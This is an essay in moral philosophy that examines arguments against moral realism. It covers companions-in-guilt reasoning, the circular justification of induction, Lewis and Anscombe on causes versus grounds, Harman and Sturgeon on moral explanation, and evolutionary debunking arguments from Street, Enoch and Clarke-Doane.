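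Cowie, in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, finds a tension between the two premises a companions in guilt argument needs, that epistemic reasons exist and that moral reasons are in the same position. Cosker-Rowland explains part of the difficulty. If our confidence that there are epistemic reasons rests on some special feature that moral reasons lack, then establishing that epistemic reasons exist does not remove doubts about moral reasons. One such feature might be the usefulness of induction for almost any aim. If epistemic reasons have no such feature, a sceptic about categorical moral reasons can ask why he should accept categorical epistemic ones.

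Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, replies that nobody can coherently deny that categorical epistemic reasons exist. He compares the denial to saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", which could be true but is absurd to assert. If he is right, the sceptic can't avoid the argument by rejecting both moral and epistemic reasons. The sceptic would still need to be persuaded that the two kinds are alike, and Campbell argues for that separately.

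Another reply is that failing at your own aims isn't a neutral test. The critics treat the counter-inductor's failure as a defect, which seems to assume that a mind ought to take effective means to its ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard argues that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless there are also principles for choosing ends. On her view, a critic who relies on the instrumental principle is already committed to principles about ends, which is more than he wanted. But he can instead predict only that counter-inductors won't get what they want, without adding that they ought to do anything about it. That is enough to distinguish rejecting induction from rejecting morality, though it doesn't make either rejection a mistake.

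### Using reason to examine reason

Even the prediction that counter-inductors will do badly depends on induction. They have done badly so far, and we expect that to continue because we expect the future to resemble the past.

We also can't avoid this by counting the worlds in which each method would succeed. Schurz considers every sequence of zeros and ones of a given length, and any method that predicts the next digit from the earlier ones. For each method, exactly one sequence produces any given pattern of right and wrong predictions, because each digit must match the prediction where the pattern has a success and differ from it where the pattern has a failure. So every method has the same record over all the sequences together. For example, induction, counter-induction and always guessing 1 each get at least eight predictions right in 56 of the 1,024 ten-digit sequences. To prefer induction,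 we have to think that we live in one of the worlds where it succeeds.

Haack (1976) argues in *The Justification of Deduction* that deduction faces a similar problem. The usual defence of modus ponens is that if "P" and "if P then Q" are both true, "Q" must be true as well, but this defence itself uses modus ponens. Haack invented a bad rule, "modus morons", which infers "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q", and argued that someone could use modus morons to defend it in the same circular way. Some logicians have since used proof theory to argue that the two rules aren't on a par. Their arguments also use logic, so they may explain to the rest of us what is wrong with modus morons, but they might not persuade someone who reasons by it.

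In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky accepts that we can examine our reasoning only by using it. Even if he trusted a computer program instead of his own brain, his brain would have made that decision. He asks how well his methods have worked, whether the universe seems to be one in which they would work, and how evolution could have produced a brain that used them. He admits that these answers form a loop, but he distinguishes this from declaring an assumption beyond question, because he keeps his own assumptions open to examination and may change them.

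His example of a bad loop is a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one stating that everything on the paper is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The first sentence supports both the second and itself, but the paper could be right about helium only by coincidence. Natural selection plausibly explains how the brain could have come to be right, since it would quickly have eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of whatever had always happened.

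The obvious objection is that we know about natural selection through induction. A counter-inductor could tell a different story about its own origins, and Yudkowsky agrees that most randomly generated minds would still be wrong after making all their beliefs consistent. He replies that we weren't randomly generated, but we know that through induction too. He also concedes that someone attached to circular logic will insist on calling it a reflective loop, and he relies on common sense to tell the two apart.

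A person who tests her belief that torture is wrong against her other moral beliefs is reasoning in a circle, but so is a scientist who tests induction by its past success. Depending on moral assumptions is therefore not enough to discredit moral reasoning. It doesn't follow that circular reasoning is as good in morality as in science. To meet Yudkowsky's test, a realist has to give a plausible account of how our moral beliefs came to be true.

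It may also be possible to defend induction without circular reasoning. In *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, Huber (2017) argues that a deductively valid argument justifies induction relative to one cognitive end, and an inductively strong argument justifies deduction relative to another. He thinks this avoids circularity because the ends are different, although he doesn't claim to have justified the two together.

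Schurz argues that induction is the best we can do, and gives up on proving that it is reliable. His method, meta-induction, takes a weighted average of the predictions of every method available to us, with weights that depend on how well each has done so far. In the long run, it provably predicts at least as well as any of those methods in every possible world, even if one of them is clairvoyance. Ordinary induction has the best record so far, so by meta-induction we should now rely on it.

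If this succeeds, the critics have found a real difference between induction and morality, because morality has no such defence. The defence would work because everyone who predicts the next ball is trying to get it right, and anyone can count the successes. People who disagree about cruelty may share no aim by which to judge their principles. But the proof wouldn't persuade every possible mind, since the Tortoise could accept every line of it and still not accept the theorem.

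## The calculator and the burning cat: what causes a belief and whether it is true

According to the debunking argument, our moral beliefs have a complete physical explanation, so we would have held them whether or not they were true. A pocket calculator is a useful test of this inference, because engineers know exactly what causes its answers and anyone can check whether the answers are right.

### Two calculators

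Someone presses 7, +, 5 and =, and the calculator shows 12. The keys set two rows of switches to 0111 and 0101, which are 7 and 5 in binary. The circuit adds the rows place by place from the right, carrying where necessary, and ends with 1100, which the display shows as "12". An engineer could describe all this fully in terms of voltages, without mentioning numbers. Yet 7 + 5 is 12, and nobody thinks the engineer's description makes this false or a matter of opinion.

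Suppose a fault in another calculator keeps the rightmost output at 1. The circuit outputs 1101, and the display shows 13. The engineer can explain this answer just as completely, so having a complete physical explanation doesn't make an answer right or wrong. To find out which calculator is right, we have to do the arithmetic.

The faulty calculator is still right whenever the correct answer is odd, because the last binary digit of an odd number is 1 anyway. It shows 13 for 7 + 6, for example. But the fault would make the last digit 1 whatever the sum, just as the stuck thermometer shows 20 degrees whatever the weather. So the causes of an answer matter when we decide whether to trust it, because they determine whether it varies with the sum in the right way, and physical causes can make it do so.

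The debunking argument depends on whether we would have believed the same thing if it had been false. We can't test a calculator this way, because 7 + 5 couldn't have been anything but 12. Instead, we enter other sums and check whether it gets them right. Many realists think basic moral principles couldn't have been otherwise either, so they will want to test moral beliefs by changing the case and keeping the principle.

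People who knew arithmetic designed the calculator and chose its circuit because it adds, which explains why its physics matches the arithmetic. If nobody designed our brains to get moral questions right, a realist needs another explanation for why they would. In the calculator example, we also assume that 7 + 5 has a right answer. Someone could build a machine that computes a "luck score" from the letters of a person's name, and it might never malfunction, but there would be nothing for its scores to be right about. Error theorists think our moral beliefs are like those scores.

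### Lewis and Anscombe

The writer C. S. Lewis thought that if the mind were purely physical, even its arithmetic would be worthless. In the first edition of *Miracles* (1947) he argued against naturalism, the doctrine that nature is all there is. (Moral naturalism is a different view, about what moral facts are.) He proposed a rule that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. For example, we ignore a man who reports snakes in the house if we know he has delirium tremens, a disorder of alcohol withdrawal that causes hallucinations. We also ignore a man's belief that a dog is dangerous if he holds it only because a black dog bit him in childhood. Lewis argued that if naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought, including the naturalist's belief in naturalism, so naturalism refutes itself.

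The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at a meeting of Oxford's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948, in a paper later reprinted in her *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981). She pointed out that Lewis had failed to distinguish irrational causes, such as prejudice and wishful thinking, from causes that are merely non-rational, such as events in the brain. Delirium tremens discredits a report of snakes because we already know that people who have it see things that aren't there. She concluded that the cause of an opinion counts against it only if we know that opinions with that kind of cause are always or usually unreasonable. Nobody knows this about brain events as such, since naturalists hold that they cause both good and bad reasoning.

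Anscombe also distinguished a thought's causes from its grounds. "Why do you think that?" can be a request for either. Suppose physiologists could explain both a scientist's brilliant reasoning and the ravings of a man with a bone pressing on his brain. Neither explanation would contain the words "true" or "valid". Lewis took this to mean that the reasoning and the ravings would be equally irrational. Anscombe replied that the physiologists were treating both men's words merely as events. To find out whether the scientist reasoned well, we have to check whether his conclusion follows from his premises, just as we have to do the sum to find out which calculator is right.

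The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it. Lewis himself had made fun of it in an earlier essay. He invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." If Anscombe is right, the argument that naturalism would discredit human thought commits the same fallacy as Mrs Bulver.

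Lewis accepted the distinction between causes and grounds but thought it made the naturalist's problem worse. If earlier physical events fully explain why someone thinks A equals C, then the fact that A and C both equal B seems to have had nothing to do with it. He would have thought it with or without good grounds. Anscombe held that a person's thought is rational if he has good reasons and they are really his reasons, whatever else is true about its causes. Lewis asked what makes them that person's reasons if they didn't bring about the thought.

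Lewis rewrote the chapter for a 1960 edition, retitled it *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, and distinguished two senses of "because". Saying that Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster gives a cause of his illness, while saying that he must be ill because he hasn't got up yet gives a ground for thinking he is ill. Lewis suggests that one thought can cause another when the thinker sees that the first supports the second. But he thinks that we know something only if the thing known determines our thought. If a bad cold fully explains the ringing in your ears, you aren't hearing anything. Similarly, if non-rational causes fully explain a conclusion, the person who reached it hasn't seen that it follows.

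Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, compares the two editions and finds that Lewis dropped the word "irrational" from the chapter but kept his original position. Smilde thinks neither Lewis nor Anscombe won and both gained. Anscombe wrote in 1981 that her criticisms still seemed fair to her, but that they had missed the depth of the problem. She thought nobody had yet explained how the grounds for a belief are connected to someone's coming to hold it.

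The calculator suggests part of an explanation. Its switches stand for numbers, and it is wired so that the states for 7 and 5 cause the state for 12. Because of this design, the cause of the answer coincides with the ground for it. If beliefs are states of the brain, a brain could also be wired so that believing the premises of a good argument causes belief in its conclusion. An essay from Pints with Jack (2023) reports a similar reply by the philosopher David Kyle Johnson, who holds that if mental events are brain events, a thinker's reasons can still explain his thoughts. The essay expresses doubt that this is a real exception to Lewis's rule.

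Lewis could answer that the calculator doesn't understand that 7 + 5 is 12, although its designers did. That is a serious objection to treating calculators as thinkers. But the inference from "physical causes completely explain this belief" to "this belief doesn't depend on what is true" still fails, because the calculator's display has only physical causes and yet depends on what the correct sum is.

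Anscombe's principle is harder to apply to moral beliefs than to beliefs about snakes. We learned that delirium tremens produces false beliefs by looking for the snakes that patients reported and not finding them. To learn whether a strict upbringing produces false moral beliefs, we would have to compare those beliefs with the moral truth, and we have only our own moral beliefs to go by.

### Harman's challenge

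In *Ethics and observation*, Harman asks what we have to assume in order to explain why people hold moral beliefs. He doesn't claim that these beliefs have bad causes. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." His training is part of the explanation, but it is reasonable to add that a proton caused the trail. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence for a proton.

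Suppose you round a corner and see some children pour petrol over a cat and set fire to it. You see at once that this is wrong. To explain your reaction, we need to assume that the children are burning the cat, that you can see them, and that you have a moral sensibility, perhaps from your upbringing, that makes you condemn such things. Adding that the act really is wrong doesn't seem to help explain why you judged it wrong.

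The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. We have reason to believe in facts of a certain kind only if they help to explain what we observe.
2. The non-moral facts of a situation and the observer's psychology are enough to explain any moral judgment she makes about it.
3. So moral facts do not help to explain moral judgments.
4. They do not help to explain anything else we observe.
5. So we have no reason to believe in moral facts.

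Harman infers from your judgment's origin in your upbringing that your having made it is evidence about you and no evidence about right and wrong. This isn't the genetic fallacy, because he doesn't conclude that the judgment is false, and an argument about evidence has to consider how the supposed evidence came about.

An obvious reply is that moral principles do explain things. For example, the principle that causing needless suffering is wrong explains why burning the cat is wrong. Harman agrees that it might, but he is trying to explain a psychological event, your thinking that the act is wrong. He also considers children who burn the cat precisely because it is wrong. Even then, he thinks, their belief that it is wrong explains their behaviour, and they would have done the same if that belief were mistaken.

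The calculator doesn't help the realist here, because Harman thinks we have evidence for arithmetic that we lack for morality. His example is almost the same sum, 5 + 7 = 12. Numbers don't cause anything, so nobody can observe them as a physicist observes a proton. But physicists constantly use mathematics to explain their observations, and this indirectly supports the mathematics. Harman sees no comparable use for moral principles.

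Harman then weakens the first step. Facts about the average American never explain anything we observe about a particular American, yet we have plenty of evidence for them because they consist of facts about real people. Moral facts might likewise consist of natural facts that do explain observations. Harman thinks this works for some value judgments. The fact that your watch keeps good time explains why it agrees with the time announced on the radio, and its being a good watch may consist of facts like that.

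It is harder to do the same for moral judgments. A doctor could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy one and distributing his organs. Most people think this would be wrong. But either choice would serve some people's interests and defeat others', and nobody has said precisely which natural fact makes it wrong to sacrifice him. Harman concludes that ethical naturalism might be true and that nihilism remains possible. His argument is therefore a challenge to realists to show that moral facts either explain something or reduce to facts that do.

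### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon took up the challenge in his 1985 essay *Moral Explanations*. He proposed a test, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009): if an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have obtained had the assumption been false. Sturgeon assumed for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, and asked whether they pass the test.

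He thinks they do. If Hitler hadn't been morally depraved, he wouldn't have done all that he did. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) includes another of Sturgeon's examples. Midshipman Woodworth had to organise the rescue of the Donner Party, a group of settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. He failed badly, and a historian explained this by concluding that he was simply no good. If he had been a better man, he would presumably have done more to save them.

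Sturgeon argues that if the children's treatment of the cat had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitously cruel (Pomona College, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, 2021). They might have been brushing the cat, or burning a toy one. You would then have seen something different and would not have judged it wrong, so the wrongness is relevant to explaining your judgment.

Sturgeon relies here on moral supervenience, the thesis that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. *Moral Supervenience* (2013) gives the example that Hitler could not have been virtuous in a world otherwise just like ours. To imagine a virtuous Hitler, we have to change something else about him. Non-naturalists usually accept supervenience too, so they can also use the test.

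Harman answered in 1986 that the test is too easy to pass. He compared Sturgeon's view with epiphenomenalism, the theory that brain events cause mental states but mental states cause nothing. An epiphenomenalist can agree that if you hadn't been in pain, you wouldn't have cried out, because the brain event that caused the cry wouldn't have happened either. Yet on his theory the pain doesn't explain the cry. A shadow can also pass the test. Suppose a falling tree casts its shadow across a car and then crushes it. If the shadow hadn't crossed the car, the tree wouldn't have been falling and the car would have survived, but the shadow didn't cause the damage.

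This is a good objection to any realist who thinks that wrongness is a further fact that merely accompanies cruelty. It doesn't refute a naturalist who thinks that the wrongness of burning the cat just is its needless cruelty, because on her view you saw the wrongness when you saw the cruelty. But she has to defend that identity, and the counterfactual test doesn't establish it. In *Moral explanation*, Majors (2007) surveys the limits of the test and urges non-naturalists to remain open to the idea that moral properties have a causal role.

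Harman had already given another reason for doubt in 1977, when he compared moral facts to colours. Even if we can one day explain colour perception entirely in terms of surfaces, light and nerves, we will still find it convenient to say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman thought moral facts were never useful even in this way, because it always seems more accurate to explain a moral judgment by citing the moral views of the person who made it.

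Woodworth's case makes this claim look too strong, at least for explanations of what people do. One could replace "no good" with a list of his faults, but the list might be long and wouldn't make it obvious why the same man failed in so many ways. "Yellow" is useful for a similar reason, since surfaces with different physical structures can all be yellow. Harman could reply that the historian's remark explains Woodworth's conduct only because it suggests the list, and that the disapproval it expresses adds nothing to the explanation.

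The more serious difficulty is that people with terrible principles can use Sturgeon's argument too. An onlooker who admires gratuitous cruelty could say that if burning the cat hadn't been admirable, it wouldn't have been cruel, and he wouldn't have admired it. Given his principle, the act's being admirable passes the test, just as its being wrong does given ours.

Sturgeon replies that physics depends on background assumptions in the same way. A physicist counts the trail as evidence of a proton because he already accepts a theory about what protons do in cloud chambers. If that theory were false and something else had made the trail, he would still think it was a proton's. So if we let the physicist assume his theory when he explains his observations, we should be allowed to assume that cruelty is wrong when we explain ours.

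That is a fair reply to Harman's original contrast. But physicists with rival theories can usually find an experiment whose result they predict differently, whereas you and the admirer of cruelty could agree on every prediction about the cat, the children and each other's reactions. Sturgeon shows that someone who already accepts ordinary moral principles has no reason to think moral facts explain nothing, but he doesn't show how observation could support those principles against the admirer's.

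The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord. Suppose you think your belief that torture is wrong is justified, and that a belief is justified only if it is suitably sensitive to the truth. You are then committed to thinking that the wrongness of torture partly explains your belief, so you can't consistently hold that moral facts explain nothing. This is a problem for people who want to keep their moral convictions while accepting Harman's third step. An error theorist has no such convictions, and a non-naturalist may deny that justification requires this kind of sensitivity.

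### What deliberation requires

Many non-naturalists concede that moral facts explain no observations but reject the first step of Harman's argument. They can reply that this step is itself a claim about what we have reason to believe, and that facts of that kind don't obviously explain observations either. By its own standard, then, we may have no reason to accept it. Harman could defend it as a summary of how successful inquiry works, but he would still be telling us that we ought to form our beliefs in that way.

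This objection leaves the non-naturalist without any positive reason to believe in moral facts. Enoch tries to supply one in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). We believe in protons because they figure in the best explanation of what we see, and Enoch asks what entitles us to do this. He answers that we can't reasonably give up trying to understand the world, and that we can't understand it without relying on our best explanations. He argues that we are justified in believing in anything that is indispensable to a project we can't reasonably abandon.

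Enoch thinks deliberation, or making up one's mind what to do, is another such project. It differs from picking one of two identical tins of soup, where it doesn't matter which you take. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give up her job to look after her father, and worries that she may get it wrong. Her desires won't settle the matter, because she also has to decide how much weight they deserve. Enoch concludes that she is committed to there being an answer that her choice doesn't create. If deliberation is indispensable to us, and truths about what we have reason to do are indispensable to deliberation, then we are justified in believing that such truths exist, even if they explain nothing.

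A sceptic may say that at most this shows she has to believe in normative truths while she deliberates, which doesn't make the belief true. Enoch can reply that the same objection applies to explanation, since our need to understand the world doesn't guarantee that the world is intelligible. But the two cases aren't quite alike, because the physicist has failed to explain the trail if there are no protons, whereas the woman will still reach a decision and be able to act on it if there are no normative truths. Enoch has to insist that she was trying to reach the right decision, and that reaching just any decision would not have been a success.

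A constructivist can accept that too. On this view, she may be trying to find out what she would choose if she were fully informed and had thought clearly about everything she cares about. She could easily be wrong about that, and choosing something tonight wouldn't make it the right answer. But the answer would still depend on her attitudes, so this wouldn't support robust realism. Enoch thinks this doesn't capture how the question seems to her, since she can also ask whether what she cares about is worth caring about. It is hard to know how much weight to give to how the question seems to her.

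Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about reasons for action in general. A man working out the cruellest way to hurt an enemy is also deliberating and wants to get it right. So deliberation may justify belief in some normative truths without establishing that cruelty is wrong. Enoch gives a separate argument for the objectivity of morality, based on how people ought to settle conflicts with one another. The argument from deliberation also doesn't explain how people who evolved and grew up as we did could have come to know normative truths if those truths had no effect on us.

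## Humans raised like hive-bees: evolution as the cause of moral belief

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), thought that a social animal as intelligent as humans would acquire a conscience, but not necessarily the same as ours. He compared morality with the sense of beauty, which leads different animals to admire very different things. In his extreme example, if people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would, like worker bees, "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

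Worker bees drive out or kill the drones, who are their brothers, when food runs short in autumn. Raising a human baby in a hive wouldn't give it a worker's conscience, so we have to imagine a species whose ancestors lived like bees for a very long time.

Unlike the calculator, our conscience had no designer, and neither did the hive people's. Evolution shaped both, favouring whatever left the most descendants. The hive therefore raises the question of why causes of this kind should have led us to the truth, which is harder than whether our moral beliefs have causes. Even if an evolutionary origin doesn't meet Anscombe's condition for discrediting an opinion by its cause, it gives us reason for suspicion, because evolution could have produced the opposite belief, held with the same conviction.

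Evolution also gave us the brains we use to do arithmetic, and few people distrust arithmetic for that reason. Horn's *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism* examines the hypothesis that evolution pushed us towards some moral judgments and away from others. This goes further than saying that our capacity for moral thought evolved.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) used that hypothesis to argue against any view on which some truths about what is valuable, or what we have reason to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Robust moral realism is one such view.

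A creature that took danger as a reason to jump off a cliff, or attacked its own offspring, would leave few descendants to inherit those tendencies. People in very different cultures think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Hardly anyone thinks a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others that have groomed them or shared food with them. Street concludes that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.

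On Sharon Street's account, our ancestors inherited crude tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, as a bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks. The belief that one ought to return favours is not itself inherited. Reflective judgments like it grew out of these tendencies much later, so very different tendencies would have led to very different judgments. Street imagines humans who had evolved like lions, with males who felt called upon to kill offspring that weren't theirs, and humans like social insects, who valued their own survival only so far as it was useful to the community. She admits that such evolutionary claims are speculative, and argues only that certain conclusions follow if they are roughly right.

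Hufendiek (2025), in *Questioning origins*, argues that claims about where morality came from are often "mixed claims", which combine a causal history with ethical or metaethical assumptions about what makes us moral. Darwin, for example, credits the hive people with a conscience because they feel bound by duty, but someone who thinks morality requires concern for every person might say they had evolved something else. That objection wouldn't help a realist much, because she would still have to explain why we were lucky enough to evolve morality instead.

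Realists have to say how natural selection is related to moral truth, and Street argues that they have no acceptable answer. If there is no relation, trusting our moral beliefs would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. So many sets of values are conceivable that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the ones that helped our ancestors to reproduce were also the true ones. A realist who denies any relation should therefore conclude that most of our moral beliefs are probably wrong.

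Suppose instead that there is a relation. The obvious suggestion is that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. She prefers a rival, the adaptive link account, on which certain attitudes helped our ancestors to reproduce only because of the behaviour those attitudes produced. Touching a hot surface makes you pull your hand away, and receiving a favour makes you feel that you should return it. Both mechanisms link a situation to a useful response, and the second would have been just as useful if there were no moral truths.

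The adaptive link account is simpler, because it explains our moral beliefs without assuming any moral truths. It also makes clear how the advantage arose. An animal that doesn't notice a fire may burn to death, but most animals would gain nothing by detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves. Some truths, then, aren't worth the effort of detecting, and it is hard to see how missing a non-natural moral truth would have harmed an ancestor.

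Street also thinks the adaptive link account explains more than the tracking account. People tend to favour members of their own group, which makes sense if this tendency directed help to relatives and to those likely to return it. The tracking account could explain the tendency only if outsiders mattered less, which many people now deny.

A naturalist seems better placed, since natural facts can affect an animal's chances of survival. If wrongness is needless suffering, perhaps our ancestors gained by noticing it, as they gained by noticing fires. Street replies that this only postpones the problem. The naturalist has to be right that wrongness is needless suffering rather than, say, damage to the hive, and natural selection would have influenced that belief too.

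The dilemma doesn't show that there are no independent moral truths. A realist could accept the first option and hold that such truths exist but we have no way of knowing them. Street finds this scepticism too implausible and gives up realism instead. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that the two agree. But if the hive women would still value killing their brothers after full reflection, a constructivist may have to say that they have reason to do it. Korman and Locke, in *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism*, mention a related drawback, that constructivists seem committed to saying that we can change what is right merely by changing our minds.

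### Reflection

People can question the moral tendencies they inherit. Attitudes to slavery and judicial torture changed within a few centuries, far too fast for natural selection to have caused the change. Perhaps reflection has corrected errors that evolution introduced into moral beliefs.

Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But we can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments, together with the non-moral facts. She thinks that if the judgments we started with were mostly wrong, testing them this way is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

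A thoughtful woman raised like a hive-bee might notice that her sisters kill some of their brothers and spare others for no good reason. She might conclude that fairness requires killing all the brothers. This would make her outlook more consistent but no closer to ours.

McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking*, also denies that reflection is independent of evolution, because reflection relies on a grasp of moral properties, which evolved before we began to reflect. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge*, a summary of a dissertation, similarly argues that if our starting points include prejudice against outsiders and aggression under threat, making our beliefs coherent may simply refine these tendencies.

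A lot depends on how unreliable our initial moral judgments were. Suppose eleven independent judgments bear on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, so combining the judgments makes error more likely. Real moral judgments aren't independent, and reflection is more than counting votes. Still, if evolution had made our initial judgments even modestly more likely to be right than wrong, reflection might have corrected the remaining errors.

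### Enoch's third factor

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) thinks the strongest version of the challenge is to explain the correlation between our normative beliefs and the independent normative truths. He tries to show that evolution did give us a head start toward those truths.

When two things go together, often one causes the other or consists of it. Enoch can't explain the link between moral truths and moral beliefs in either way, because he thinks moral truths cause nothing and don't depend on what we believe. But low air pressure explains why a falling barometer and a coming storm go together, though neither causes the other. Enoch looks for a similar third factor to connect moral belief and truth.

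Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, describes his solution, which we can set out in six steps:

1. Survival and reproduction are at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection favours creatures that survive and reproduce.
3. Creatures tend to do what they think is good, so selection favours those that think well of whatever helps them to survive and reproduce.
4. We are products of natural selection, so we tend to think well of such things.
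5. By step 1, such things usually are somewhat good.
6. So our beliefs about what is good are true more often than chance would predict.

We believe, for example, that parents should feed their children. We hold this belief because ancestors who felt this way had more children who survived. It is true at least partly because it is good for children to survive. Survival therefore helps to explain both the belief and its truth, although neither produced the other.

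Enoch can accept all of the adaptive link account. Street argued that realists who see any relation between natural selection and moral truth must adopt the tracking account. If Enoch's explanation works, she was wrong about that, because it doesn't require anyone to have perceived a moral truth in order to survive.

Step 1 is also quite modest. Survival needn't be the most important good, or good in itself, and an especially evil creature's survival might be bad. Enoch doesn't have to explain why our moral beliefs are highly reliable, since no realist thinks our intuitions are infallible. He needs only a loose correlation between our moral beliefs and the moral truths, which people can then improve by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies.

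One coincidence remains, which is that natural selection favours something good. Enoch doubts that selection could have favoured anything else. He thinks one coincidence is less troubling than a separate one for each true moral belief. He also thinks similar luck may explain other abilities, such as mathematics. Even if this coincidence counts somewhat against realism, he thinks realism could still be the most plausible view overall.

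The hive people are a difficult case for Enoch, because natural selection favoured survival and reproduction among their ancestors too. Killing their brothers helped their hives survive, so his argument supports their belief that they should do it. He can answer that they are right about the value of survival but wrong about killing their brothers, since he claimed only a loose correlation between evolved moral beliefs and moral truths.

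But a loose correlation leaves much of our own morality unsupported. The six steps do little to support the belief that it is wrong to torture a stranger for fun, because our ancestors often had nothing to gain from a stranger's survival. Enoch needs reflection to get us from the value of our own survival to the claims of strangers, and the hive people can reflect too. A reader of Philosophical Disquisitions thought mathematics was in a better position. Mathematical truths are so closely connected that the few which shaped our brains might lead us to the rest. It is much less clear that we could work out the rest of morality from the value of reproduction.

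### Assuming that survival is good

Step 1 is a moral claim, and natural selection probably explains why we find it so plausible. Korman and Locke say that third-factor theorists seem to "unabashedly beg the question against the debunker". A hive philosopher could start by assuming that only the good of the hive matters and then explain why her people's moral beliefs are mostly true.

A common reply is that we defend our trust in perception in the same way. We explain why eyesight is reliable by describing how light travels from objects to the retina, and we learned about light and retinas partly by looking. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, points out that people were presumably justified in trusting their senses long before they could explain why the senses are reliable, and that we still have only a sketch of an explanation. If we can explain sight while assuming that we see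 more or less accurately, perhaps we can explain moral belief while assuming that survival is good.

A realist can add that the debunker needs moral assumptions too, just as nobody can tell whether the wind is blowing a boat off course without some idea of where its destination is. If survival is good, evolution pushed our moral beliefs in roughly the right direction. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we have no reason to think either that it did or that it didn't. Street argues that we are unlikely to have arrived at the right moral truths because a huge number are conceivable. But being able to conceive of many answers doesn't make them equally probable.

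Clarke-Doane thinks that arguments from what is conceivable would cast doubt on too much. It is conceivable that the world contains particles arranged like kitchens, tables and diners but no restaurants, and some metaphysicians believe something like this. Being a restaurant also seems to cause nothing that a more basic description couldn't account for. Yet no philosopher concludes that we can't explain why our beliefs about restaurants are reliable.

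The comparison with eyesight is weaker in two ways. First, people who used their eyes to investigate their eyes could have discovered serious faults, and they did discover some, such as the blind spot. But if people start by assuming values that helped their ancestors to reproduce, a third-factor explanation will usually support those values. Second, an object helps to cause our experience of seeing it, whereas the goodness of survival does nothing to explain why we believe that survival is good. So the circularity may be acceptable, but the explanation gives little support to anyone who isn't already confident of step 1.

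### Sensitivity and safety

In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020) consider what a debunking argument would have to show. Evidence can rebut a belief by giving us reason to think it false, or undermine it by taking away our reason to trust it. For example, learning that a thermometer is stuck undermines a belief based on its reading, while a different reading from a working thermometer rebuts that belief.

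A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false, and safe if we could not easily have been wrong. Modal Security is the principle that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt the belief's sensitivity or safety. Clarke-Doane and Baras write that this principle seems to make evolutionary debunking arguments against moral realism unsound. Clarke-Doane also uses it against a parallel argument that realists about mathematics can't explain how we know about numbers.

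In Clarke-Doane's example, George believes that the Diner is a restaurant. If it hadn't been one, people wouldn't have paid to be served food there and George wouldn't have believed it was, so his belief is sensitive. Beliefs about particular acts, such as burning the cat, can be sensitive in the same way, as Sturgeon's reply to Harman suggested.

Many realists, however, think that basic moral principles couldn't have been otherwise. If they are right, testing whether our belief in a principle is sensitive means asking what we would have believed in an impossible situation, one where the principle is false. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any claim about what would have happened in an impossible situation is trivially true, so the belief passes automatically. Even a lucky guess at a mathematical theorem would pass, so the test is uninformative for beliefs of this kind.

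Safety is more informative. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. It could easily have been wrong if the truth could easily have been different while we kept the same belief, or if we could easily have believed the opposite while the truth stayed the same. A necessary truth could not have been different, so the safety of our belief in it depends on whether we could easily have believed otherwise.

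Darwin's case probably doesn't show that we could easily have believed it right to kill our brothers, because something could easily have happened only if a fairly small change to actual history would have brought it about. The last common ancestor of humans and bees lived more than 500 million years ago, and our ancestors would have needed a completely different way of reproducing to end up living in hives. Apes that have few children, grow slowly and depend on their relatives would probably have come to care about their brothers in most conditions they were likely to meet. If killing one's brother for the good of the group is necessarily wrong, our belief that it is wrong may well be safe. This has the odd result that a true moral belief is safer the more firmly natural selection fixed it.

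The hive people could say the same about their own belief. Their history couldn't easily have been different either, so they couldn't easily have thought it wrong to kill their brothers. The table shows how the tests apply if the two peoples disagree about a basic principle that holds for everyone.

| Belief | If the killing is wrong | If it is a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ours, that it is wrong | True, trivially sensitive and probably safe | False, so neither sensitive nor safe |
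| The hive people's, that it is a duty | False, so neither sensitive nor safe | True, trivially sensitive and probably safe |

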